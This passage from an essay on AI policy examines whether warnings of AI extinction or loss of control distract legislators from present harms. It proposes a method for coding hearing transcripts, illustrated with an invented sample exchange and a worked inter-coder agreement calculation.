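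Hoes said in a statement from the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. She was right to include the qualifier, because participants in the experiments could rate both dangers highly, while a senator with five minutes has to choose which one to ask about. Distraction in a legislature would show up in questions, staff time and budgets, which the experiments did not measure.

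Participants in the third experiment also rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as that of immediate harms. The rating scale may have capped the difference, since someone who gave deepfakes an eight could rate human extinction at most two points higher.

The evidence from legislatures favours the complaint that warnings of extinction get turned into other problems over the complaint that they distract from present harms. None of the 18 state committees mentioned extinction, so it cannot have led them to neglect present harms. In the Senate, members asked mostly about elections, privacy, copyright and children, and Leach attributes the lack of attention to some present harms mainly to the promise of future benefits. The best case for the distraction complaint comes from Europe, where the EU's code of practice put loss of control ahead of several risks to rights.

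Both camps also complain that legislators reduce their concerns to familiar procedures, whether the concern is extinction or an ordinary harm. Legislators answered concerns about bias with risk assessments and concerns about privacy with consent buttons.

### Coding the answers

No published study appears to have coded every AI hearing for how members answered each extinction-level warning. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on how people talk about AI as still relatively small. Two studies come close, but neither connects warnings with the replies to them. *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, an April 2026 conference paper, uses software to find the main themes in presidential speeches and congressional records on AI. *How Are Politicians Informed?* examines which kinds of witnesses committees invite. It covers many committees and years, so a study of every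 AI hearing would be manageable in scale.

A coder would first mark each claim that AI could kill nearly everyone or permanently take control, then classify the next thing a member said about it. The categories could be the five operations (substitution, listing, capping, rerouting and counter-framing), a direct answer, and no answer. Here are three lines from an invented hearing.

| Speaker | Words | Code |
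|---|---|---|
| Witness | "These systems could take control from us, and we would never get it back." | Extinction-level warning, by loss of control |
| Senator | "That worries me too. If one of them shuts down a hospital, who pays?" | Rerouting, to liability law |
| Witness | "The hospital could sue, Senator. I'm describing a case where there's nobody left to sue." | Correction by the witness |

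Coders could disagree about the second line. It might count as substitution, because the threat is now to a hospital rather than the human race, or as rerouting, because an AI system still causes the harm. The study would need a rule, such as coding a line as rerouting whenever the AI is still acting against its operators' wishes. The third line matters because the senator's next words would help show whether he had misheard the warning, doubted it, or was looking for a law that could handle it.

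Two people would have to code the same replies separately. Suppose they sort 100 replies into "translated" and "answered directly", each puts 70 in the first group, and they agree on 80. They would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that allows for chance, is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which many researchers would consider too low to rely on. The coders would have to clarify their rules and start again.

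The study would also need a comparison group, because members often change the subject. A finding that they translated 75 per cent of extinction warnings into familiar policy problems would mean little if they also steered away from 70 per cent of warnings about scams. Coders should therefore apply the same scheme to ordinary harms raised at the same hearings.

The same transcripts could test the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms, by counting how many questions members asked about those harms at hearings with and without such a warning. Committees that invite people like Kokotajlo probably differ from those that don't, so a fairer test would compare the same committees before and after Coxon's post of September 2026. That test would miss what senators said in closed meetings, including the 2023 forum on doomsday scenarios.
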